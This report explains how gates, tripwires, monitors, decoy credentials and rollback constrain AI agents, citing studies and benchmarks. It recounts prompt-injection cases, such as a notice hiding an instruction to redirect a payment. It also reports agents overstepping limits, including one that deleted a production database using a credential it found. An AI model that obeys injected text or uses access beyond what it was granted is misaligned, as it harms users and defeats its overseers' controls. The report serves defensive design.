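An agent should need permission for any action that could do serious harm and that the user's request doesn't clearly cover. A capability gate, which sits outside the model, enforces this by allowing a proposed tool call, refusing it or asking a person. In the database repair, for example, a gate could let the agent query the test database freely but stop it from connecting to production. If a gate asks about many harmless actions, people stop reading the requests.

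### Allow-lists and deny-lists

The simplest gate is a fixed list. The user or vendor decides in advance which tools or commands the agent may use (an allow-list) or may not use (a deny-list). The scaffold checks each call against the list and returns an error to the agent if the call is forbidden.

A tool's name reveals little about what a particular call will do. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks with planted attacks. A user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the standing rent payment. Hidden text in the notice tells the agent to redirect a different standing payment to an attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a list of permitted tool names must allow both or neither.

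Users also write lists that are too broad. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run any code.

### Permission prompts

A gate can instead require the user's approval for each action. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Claude Code's default at the time was to let the agent read files freely but require approval to edit them or run commands. The user decides based on the text of the request and what they know about the task. Refusing one command doesn't tell the agent whether to try a similar one, so Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. Their study drew on 18 interviews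 and a survey of 115 software practitioners.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier. This doesn't prove that they aren't paying attention, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only one in 100 were dangerous. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, but they may do so because they want a different design.

A test with planted commands is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers, and Anthropic published the result to support making automatic approval the default. Still, the decline over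 a session is consistent with approval fatigue.

People can do better when sessions are short and bad requests are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. The results imply that participants who approved each action separately blocked roughly 60% of those seven actions.

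Another group in the experiment set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were still prompted for most decisions. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

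Both the number of permission prompts and their wording contribute to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do (some reports fall into both groups). For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains to run.

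*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that requiring approval more often can make a deployment less safe. A reviewer on the three-hundredth request may approve a malicious action that a reviewer with only five requests would catch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that teams plant known errors in an agent's output, a form of fault injection, to check whether reviewers are still paying attention.

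### Rules over tool arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks a tool call's arguments as well as the tool's name. A language model writes a set of rules for each task from the user's request, and an ordinary program checks every call against them. The system blocks any call that no rule allows and tells the agent why, so the agent can continue in another way.

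The rules can change as the agent finds new information. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. One task on the list is to send the user a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace chat program, so the model proposes rules for reading emails and posting to Slack. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model restricts messages to that name.

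Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent uses a solver, a program that can prove logical statements, to check whether a proposed rule change only narrows what the agent may do. It applies narrowing changes automatically and requires approval for any others. If an email contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker, the model might be fooled into proposing a rule that allows the forwarding. That rule would expand the agent's permissions, so it could not take effect without approval.

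On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. In these tests, every expansion of the agent's permissions was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, so a reviewer has far fewer decisions to make than with a prompt for every action. The main tests used GPT-4o, an old model that is easy to fool. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

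*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent checks only tool calls, so an attack that changes the agent's written answer gets through. Progent's protection also depends on having the right rules. In the rent task, Sharma and colleagues found that Progent allowed the correct new payment of 1,200 but would also have allowed a payment of 0.01.

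### Limits on untrusted data

CaMeL, which Google Research released in 2025, restricts how untrusted text can influence an agent. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a program specifying which tools to call and in what order. A quarantined model with no access to tools extracts information from emails, web pages and files. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that the software running the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a security policy before each tool call. An injected instruction therefore can't add a step to the plan, and the policy can refuse a payment whose recipient came from an untrusted email.

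This can also block legitimate work. In the rent task, the new amount has to come from the landlord's notice, which is untrusted, and this is probably why CaMeL refused the correct payment.

### Approval by a classifier

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, approves or blocks actions instead of the user. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026. It allows file reads and edits inside the project without calling the classifier, which checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions. The classifier's fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reviews those blocked actions using written reasoning. Anthropic found that the second stage cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

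The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier's decision, and the tools' outputs because they may contain injected text. The classifier therefore can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented.

After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user. If no user is available, the scaffold ends the run.

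How many dangerous actions the classifier misses depends heavily on the test.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| The planted commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| 128 ambiguous requests to manage servers and software | 81% |

The first three results come from Anthropic, and the last comes from an independent stress test summarized in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Many of the misses in that test were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Anthropic has changed the classifier since then, but the pattern fits Anthropic's own account of the errors. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR"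 has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

### How much each gate leaves open

Sharma and colleagues tested each gate on calls that an agent might have made, whereas an attack test covers only the calls that it did make. For each of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, they generated calls that the task did not need, such as a payment to the wrong account. They weighted each call by its possible harm, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action involving money or other people. In a separate test, they counted how many tasks an agent completed with and without the gate.

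| Gate | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Planted attacks it would permit | Tasks completed without the gate → with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow-list of tool names | 36% | 99 of 609 | Not measured |
| Progent | 10% | 34 of 609 | 88% → 88% |
| CaMeL | 9% | 16 of 609 | 87% → 65% |
| Auto mode | 30% | 74 of 581 | 92% → 89% |

Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the rules for Progent and the plans for CaMeL, and judged the calls for auto mode. The allow-list, a baseline that permits only the tools each task needs, uses no model. Progent and CaMeL left similar amounts open, within the margin of error, but CaMeL lowered task completion by 22 points, while Progent did not lower it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL's drop will shrink as models get better at planning. One comparison points the other way, since the drop was only 4 points with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

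Auto mode did little better than a list of tool names, but it tries to stop only destructive, irreversible or external actions, not every unnecessary one. Its result is also less certain, because Sharma and colleagues had to use the system prompt to tell the agent to propose each call. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, presumably because it treated the message as the user's consent.

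### Judging effects instead of commands

A gate that checks only the command can't distinguish a safe script from a harmful one with the same name. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which normally deletes temporary build files. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, and that could include the source code.

The Caper system runs each command in a disposable copy of the agent's environment with no network access. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. A model compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

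Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool destroys a file, each paired with a version in which the tool is safe.

| Approver | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe versions wrongly blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model without the report of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The auto mode test used GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so it evaluated Anthropic's design but not the model Anthropic uses. Caper's advantage was smaller on SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, where 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approver. The agent completed fewer SABER tasks safely with Caper (48.6%) than with no approver (57.4%), partly because it more often declined a task or paused to ask.

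Caper can't try out a command on a remote database, because it can't reverse effects outside the copy. In the database repair it would block the network connection and report the production address, which might be enough for the model to refuse. A malicious program could also detect that it is running in the copy and wait to do harm.

An approver that looks at the evidence may catch mistakes the agent missed. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to analyze 95 failed runs, mostly on question-answering tasks. The original error typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Auto mode's classifier would not receive most evidence of this kind, because Anthropic removes tool outputs from the classifier's input to protect it from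 injected text. In the database repair, for example, it would not receive a note in the settings file that the address belongs to production.

### Lowering permissions after an attack

An attack is also a reason to trust the rest of the run less. In *SAFEHARNESS*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a system of the same name that responds to an attack by removing the agent's permissions in steps, a form of graceful degradation.

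| Level | What the agent can still do |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Use every tool |
| 1 | Everything except destructive actions |
| 2 | Read, write and run programs, with no network tools |
| 3 | Read and write |
| 4 | Read only |

SafeHarness gives each tool call a risk score. A separate model classifies the doubtful calls, and if the result is still uncertain, a further check tests whether the call follows from the user's request or from an injected instruction. If the check finds an injection, SafeHarness blocks the call, restores the last saved state and lowers the agent's permissions by one level. If the separate model classifies a call as unsafe, SafeHarness also lowers permissions by one level but doesn't restore the saved state. The agent regains one level after a set number of safe actions, such as five.

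Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 simulated tasks, with no attack and with five kinds of attack. In the simplest scaffold, with DeepSeek-V3.2 in non-reasoning mode, unsafe behavior fell from 51.2% to 28.7% and successful attacks from 49.2% to 26.4%. The share of tasks that got a meaningful response stayed at about 95%. In a scaffold where a second agent reviewed the first one's actions, that share fell from 86.5% to 77.9%.

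The evidence that lowering permissions helps is weak, because the main results measure all of SafeHarness together, including its filters for suspicious text. A safety policy in the agent's prompt, with no enforcement, reduced unsafe behavior to 40.7%, and that reduction was almost half of the total improvement. GPT-4o-mini was the judge both inside SafeHarness and for the final results, so the evaluation may have missed the same dangerous actions that SafeHarness missed.

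The order of the levels suits attacks that destroy data better than attacks that steal it, because after one detected attack the agent can still use the network and could send out a password. The automatic recovery is also risky, since five harmless file reads don't show that the danger has passed. As with circuit breakers, a person should restore the permissions if the blocked action was consequential.

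### A gate compared with a fuse

A fuse needs only a known limit, whereas a gate has to classify each action correctly. Suppose a gate misses 17% of harmful calls and an agent proposes three harmful calls. If the gate's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one call gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. If the calls are so similar that the gate misses all of them or none, the chance stays at 17%. "Do failure paths hold when an agent looks for another way?" discusses agents that keep trying after a refusal.

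An agent's closest equivalent to a fuse is a narrowly scoped, short-lived credential. For the database repair, the scaffold could issue a password that works only on the test database, can change only the corrupt table and expires after an hour. If the agent tries this password on the production database, the login fails without anyone having to work out what the agent intended or whether its next command is dangerous.

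| Check | What has to be right | How the production table could still be lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow-list of tool names | The list leaves out the database tool | The repair needs that tool, so the list allows it |
| Permission prompt | The user notices the production address | The user approves out of habit |
| Progent | The rules name the test database's address | Someone approves an expansion to production |
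| CaMeL | The policy accepts only an address from the user | The policy also accepts addresses from project files |
| Auto mode | The classifier sees that the user didn't authorize a change to production | It takes "repair the database" as consent |
| Scoped credential | The credential opens only the test database | The agent finds a wider one |

The last row matters because the agent in the example found a wider credential. Giving it a narrower one would not have helped while the production password was still in the settings file. The service also has to enforce a credential's limits, which Railway failed to do for the PocketOS token.

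A person still has to judge where to set the limit, but does so once, before the task, and can test it by checking that production rejects the password. SafeHarness similarly gives each tool a signed token that expires and allows only a fixed number of calls. A single call can delete a database, so limiting which systems and operations a credential covers matters more than limiting the number of calls.

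A short-lived credential can also cause a false trip if it expires after the agent drops the test table but before the agent rebuilds it. If the database supports it, the agent can avoid this by running the repair as a single transaction, which the database applies completely or not at all.

Restricting an agent's credentials can't prevent mistakes that depend on what an action means, such as emailing the wrong customer. A reviewer still needs to approve such actions, preferably after seeing the likely effect and whether anyone can undo it (see "Which agent actions can be undone?"). The more actions the credentials block, the fewer requests the reviewer has to read.

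## When should an agent be stopped, and by what?

A tripwire automatically halts or restricts an agent when a set condition occurs, such as spending more than $50 on one task. Unlike a gate, which allows or blocks a single action, a tripwire can end the whole run. Tripwires are useful if false trips do little harm or if legitimate work almost never sets them off. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can do damage, so designers need to decide beforehand what state a stop should leave the system in.

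### Limits on spending, time and repeated calls

The simplest tripwire is a budget. The scaffold counts dollars, minutes, model turns or calls to the same tool, and ends the run when the count reaches a limit. This stops an agent stuck in a loop without relying on the agent's own assessment of its progress. But the count doesn't reflect what the calls do. The PocketOS agent deleted a production database with one request, which would have fit within any workable budget.

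A budget also stops legitimate agents. If a team sets a time limit that 99% of legitimate tasks stay under, the limit will interrupt the other 1%. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes a run in which five attacking agents and one legitimate agent used a mock records service under a 180-second limit. All six shared one computer and got through only about five model turns each. Every agent ran out of time, and the legitimate one never completed its export. The attackers stole nothing, but Ghifiardi credits the time limit for that, not the service's defenses.

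### Decoy credentials and fake tools

A decoy credential is a fake password or key that opens nothing and alerts the operator when someone tries it. Security teams have long planted decoys to catch human intruders, because a legitimate user has no reason to use them. In the database repair, a decoy in the settings file could alert the operator when the agent tried a credential nobody had given it, before the agent reached production.

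A decoy has to be where the agent will look. In two early runs, Ghifiardi placed decoys beside a real weakness, a debugging page that leaked a working key. The attacking agent read the key, exported the protected records in six requests and never touched a decoy. Ghifiardi then put the decoy on the debugging page and ran 60 sessions with another small model.

| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent took the records | Sessions in which it lost access |
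| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Offers a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak prevented the theft by itself. The decoy's contribution was to identify the attacker and cut it off.

In another run, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but fetched the debugging page, used the key it found there instead, and lost its access. Ghifiardi counts this as a false positive because the agent wasn't an attacker. A deployer worried about overreach could reasonably count it as a true positive, since the PocketOS agent also used a credential it had found. In a later run, a legitimate agent saw the decoy and didn't use it.

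Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, estimate how often a thief would pick a decoy. If *m* real credentials and *k* decoys are visible, the thief takes one at random, and the detector misses a leaked decoy with probability β, the chance of catching the thief is

*k*(1 − β)/(*m* + *k*)

With two real credentials, three decoys and a perfect detector, the chance of catching an agent before it uses a real credential is 60%. Raising that to 90% would take 18 decoys in total. These figures hold only if nothing shows which credentials are real. In the database repair, the production address beside the password would show that the password is real.

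Tools can be decoys too. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) gave agents three fake tools with names such as `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server`, planted five fake credentials and checked values such as bank account numbers against an approved list. The combination detected 117 of 129 successful prompt injections against GPT-4o mini, an old model, and raised no false alarms in 485 ordinary runs. The paper also reports 125 detections out of 125 for GPT-5 mini, but this figure is hard to interpret because the paper elsewhere records no successful attacks on that model.

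The approved list, a gate over arguments, produced about two thirds of the detections on GPT-4o mini. The fake credentials never triggered a detection in the standard tests because those agents didn't open the files that held them. Agents called the fake tools 87 times despite being warned that they were traps. Tools with such blatant names catch agents that are following an attacker, but an agent that has confused two databases would have no reason to call one.

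### Checks on inputs and outputs

OpenAI's toolkit for building agents includes checks called guardrails. When a check fails, it raises an error called a tripwire, and the toolkit halts the run. OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes three kinds: input guardrails check the user's request, output guardrails check the final answer, and tool guardrails check calls to a particular tool, though each kind leaves some things unchecked.

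- **Between the first agent and the last.** When several agents work in a chain, input guardrails run only on the first and output guardrails only on the last. The consequential action usually happens in between.
- **Before the check finishes.** By default, an input guardrail runs at the same time as the agent, which saves time. The agent may already have used its tools when the guardrail trips. A developer can make the guardrail run first.
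- **Built-in tools.** Tool guardrails don't cover the toolkit's own tools for running shell commands, operating a computer or editing files. A coding agent could drop a table through the shell without triggering one.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that produces the side effect.

The check itself can also crash. OpenAI offers a separate guardrail library that, by default, continues after such a crash as if the check had found no problem. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode, although it lets the agent proceed without a working check. A stricter setting raises an error instead. For agents doing security work, OpenAI's guide recommends refusing the action if the review times out or becomes unavailable.

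### Monitors that read behavior

A monitor is a program, often another model, that reads what an agent writes or does and looks for signs of trouble. It can respond to things that nobody listed in advance, but it makes more mistakes than a decoy. Chauhan and Revankar tested several monitors for credential theft on a small open model. The monitors that read the model's text flagged 8% to 18% of harmless prompts by mistake. A probe that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, flagged only 1.5%.

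The probe works before the model writes anything, so disguising the stolen password in the output doesn't defeat it. But the probe needs access to the model's internals, which customers of most commercial models don't have. The study also doesn't cover credentials that an agent passes to a tool, which is how the agent in the database repair would use one.

A monitor that checks each message separately can miss information that leaks gradually, such as a password extracted one character per turn, because each reply looks harmless. Chauhan and Revankar keep a running score of how much the conversation has revealed and block further output when the score reaches a limit. In 50 artificial conversations, this caught attacks that the separate checks missed, but the score is an estimate and the test was small.

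| Tripwire | What it detects | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget | Loops and runaway costs | One harmful call |
| Decoy credential | Use of a credential the agent wasn't given | An agent that finds a real credential first |
| Input and output checks | Forbidden requests, secrets in the final answer | Actions in between |
| Tool check | Bad arguments to the tool it guards | Calls through any other tool |
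| Behavior monitor | Suspicious content or patterns | Harm that resembles ordinary work |

All of these assume that the agent can't switch off the tripwire. "Do failure paths hold when an agent looks for another way?" examines that assumption.

### The base-rate problem

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It raises 90 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so only one alarm in 57 is real.

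Let π be the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags. The share of alarms that are real is

π*d*/(π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

Catching every harmful action would add ten true alarms and raise the share of alarms that are real only from 1.8% to 2%. For half the alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless actions.

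Few published tests are large enough to show such a rate. Rassul and Rashid calculate that their 485 clean runs are consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.79%. At that rate, a million harmless runs would produce 7,900 false alarms. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.009% would take about 33,000 runs without a false alarm.

Whether 5,000 false alarms are too many depends on what each one costs. In the example, stopping the agent at every alarm pays off if a false alarm costs less than about 1/56 of the harm that a true one prevents. If a harmful action costs $50,000, as in the first section, that limit is about $900. At $20 each, the false alarms would cost $100,000 in total, and stopping at the true ones would save $4.5 million.

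That calculation holds only if every true alarm prevents the harm, which is doubtful if a person has to read every alarm. At two minutes each, 5,090 alarms take about 170 hours. Approval fatigue would also set in, since the reviewer would see 56 false alarms for each real one. Automatic responses that disrupt the task very little, such as withdrawing one tool or moving the next step to a disposable copy, are more dependable. Stopping a long task altogether requires a trigger that legitimate work almost never sets off, such as the use of a decoy credential.

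A second monitor can recheck what the first one flags. If it had the same accuracy and its mistakes were independent, 81 true alarms and 25 false ones would remain. Real gains are likely to be smaller, because two models often flag the same harmless action. The second stage of Claude Code's auto mode cut false blocks about 21-fold, compared with the 200-fold cut that independent checks of this accuracy would give. It also let more harmful actions through.

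### Matching detection to the stakes

Another remedy is to watch the riskiest actions most closely. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, names three factors that should determine how strong the detection is.

| Factor | Calls for strong detection | Needs less |
| --- | --- | --- |
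| Stakes | Reaching personal or financial data, altering critical code | Summarizing, scheduling |
| Reversibility | Paying, deleting or overwriting data, sending messages | Working in a test environment |
| Affordances (what the agent's design lets it do) | Choosing its own tools, keeping memory between sessions | Following a fixed workflow |

This helps with false alarms because it raises the base rate of harmful actions among those monitored. Suppose that 20,000 of the million actions are both high-stakes and irreversible, and that they include 80 of the 100 harmful ones. The same monitor, applied only to these 20,000, produces 72 true alarms and about 100 false ones. It now misses 28 harmful actions instead of 10, but 20 of those 28 are less damaging or reversible.

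The factors can conflict within a single task. Scheduling a meeting is low-stakes in the report's examples, but it usually involves sending invitations, and sent messages are on the list of irreversible actions. A team therefore has to rate each tool call rather than the whole task.

Partnership on AI recommends layers of detection before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single check catches everything. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, which is another reason to monitor selectively.

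### A safe state for an agent

Stopping at the wrong moment can cause the harm it was supposed to prevent. A tripwire that halts the database repair partway can leave the test table missing, just as an expired credential can. Chemical plant operators shut equipment down in a fixed order because an abrupt stop could release the chemicals.

An agent is harder to switch off than a single machine. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where someone can intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Stopping the model doesn't cancel instructions it has already issued. If someone cuts off one tool, the program may try another, and if someone shuts down its server, it can restart elsewhere. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs. None of these steps recalls a sent message or a completed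 payment.

A safe state for an agent should meet four conditions:

1. **No half-finished writes.** The scaffold cancels calls that are still waiting, then completes or reverses the change in progress. A database transaction does the second part automatically.
2. **Credentials revoked.** Otherwise a restarted program, or another agent with the same password, could continue the work.
3. **Evidence kept.** The scaffold stores the transcript, tool calls and results where the agent can't alter them, before anyone shuts down the server.
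4. **Conditions for restarting.** Someone decides what must change before the agent runs again, and who checks that it has.

Whether the scaffold should first deal with an unfinished write or revoke the agent's credentials depends on what triggered the tripwire. After an honest mistake or an exhausted budget, it should deal with the write first, because revoking the credentials could leave the write half-finished. After a likely attack, it should revoke the credentials at once, because finishing the write might allow a theft to succeed. The scaffold can rarely determine the cause for certain, so designers can assign an order to each tripwire in advance. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes a similar distinction for catastrophes, proposing automatic breakers that reset quickly for accidents and deliberate, escalating measures against AI systems that resist control.

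Revoking access works best when each agent has its own identity. In a cloud test, Ghifiardi's system refused an attacking client's valid key within 303 milliseconds after a login to a decoy service began. Meanwhile, a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. In June 2026, by contrast, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

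The conditions for restarting an agent are easy to neglect. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat restores the original danger. Ghifiardi's system revokes access for 15 minutes, which limits the disruption from a false alarm, but some attacking agents were still trying the decoy key minutes after losing access. Anthropic restored its withdrawn models in stages, after training a classifier that blocked the known method of bypassing their safeguards.

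A pause is less disruptive than a full stop. OpenAI's toolkit can save a run's state while the run waits for a person's approval, then resume from the same point. By then, the saved state may be out of date. If a colleague has repaired the table in the meantime, the approved command could destroy good data, so the scaffold should check the database again before running it.

### How often anything stops a harmful system

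Perez studied 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified each one by what, if anything, had stopped the system, and Perez resolved disagreements under rules fixed in advance. After he excluded cases where AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained. In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was under way. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete didn't count as stopping it.

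Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical cutoff built into the system. Companies withdrawing their own products accounted for 76, government agencies for 58, courts for 41, and platforms or cloud providers for 34.

In 340 of the 972 cases where no stop occurred, a stop was available and somebody could have used it. Perez gives an example from outside AI. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts subway station, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

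The 80% figure is weak evidence about language-model agents, partly because public incident reports suffer from selection bias. Most of the incidents involve deepfakes, misinformation and similar harms. Only 120 involve systems that Perez classes as agentic, a category that includes driverless cars and robots. In 35 of those 120, a stop was possible but nobody had provided for one. The missing element was technical in 30 of the 35 cases, but only six of those 30 involved software agents.

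The coding is also uncertain. In about 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases where the models had agreed and changed the coding of five.

### What the law requires

Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. The 40 include 13 US state laws on companion chatbots, and counting those as one would still give only seven of 28. Only three of the seven provide a way to stop a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese one.

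Two articles of the AI Act are directly relevant to failure paths, and both apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 covers human oversight. Paragraph 4(e), as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the system to let the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". As Perez notes, the Act doesn't define a safe state, and it gives no public authority the power to use the button.

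Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". Providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so the Act permits a fail-safe plan but doesn't require one.

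Neither article applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists the old and new dates, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new ones.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
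| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

An agent that maintains a car rental company's booking database would probably fall outside both groups. Without these rules, its deployer would have to decide what should stop the agent and what state it should leave behind when stopped.

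## Which agent actions can be undone?

An agent or its operator can fully undo an action if they saved the earlier state, have the access to restore it, and do so before anyone outside has seen or used the change. An edit to a private file often meets these conditions, but an email to a customer doesn't, because the customer will still know what it said after the message is deleted.

Rollback restores an earlier recorded state. Where that is impossible, the alternative is compensation, a later action that offsets the effect. A refund, for example, returns the customer's money but doesn't erase the payment or cover an overdraft fee it caused. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 company survey in which 79% of respondents had reversed something an agent did.

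### Snapshots and version history

A snapshot copies a system's state at one moment, while a version history stores a series of changes so that someone can return to any point. A database transaction also allows rollback, but only until the program commits it, which makes the changes permanent. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a database tool that commits every update before it replies to the agent. When they then issued a rollback command, no open transaction was left to cancel.

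Many agent frameworks save snapshots called checkpoints. Wu and colleagues sort them by how much they cover.

| What the checkpoint saves | Example | What it restores | What it leaves as it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework state | LangGraph | Conversation, progress, intermediate results | Files, running programs, outside services |
| Workspace | Cline, Hermes | Project files and some of the conversation | Running programs, other files, outside services |
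| Whole machine | E2B | Files and memory, including running programs | Outside services |

Checkpoints also can't always restore the files they are meant to cover. By default, Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project and leaves out any file larger than 10 MB.

A team has to keep snapshots for longer than it takes to notice a failure. The silent failures that Paul and Nandy examined took 4.2 days to detect on average, so a team that deletes snapshots after one day would often have no good snapshot left. The team also has to store snapshots where the agent can't delete them, which PocketOS's hosting company failed to do.

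### Sagas

No single snapshot covers a task that uses several companies' services. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a method for long tasks in which each step is paired with a compensating step. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for the completed steps in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation. If the car booking fails, the system cancels the hotel, perhaps for a fee, and then the flight. Nothing can undo the email, so the agent has to send it last. If the agent sent it first and each booking failed 5% of the time, about 14% of customers would get a false confirmation.

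Cancellations can fail too. If each works 95% of the time, a trip that needs two of them will end with a stray booking about 10% of the time. The team then has to find out what the agent left behind. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between sessions, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If a record is wrong, the team can then list the effects that need compensation. The survey also found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offered any rollback mechanism.

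### Staged commits and delayed execution

A staged commit holds back an agent's effects until the system has checked the whole task. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies local changes to a hidden copy and puts outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. At the end, the system either applies the changes and releases the outbox, or discards both. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes a similar rule: a task commits only if it meets its conditions; otherwise the system rolls back its effects or compensates for them.

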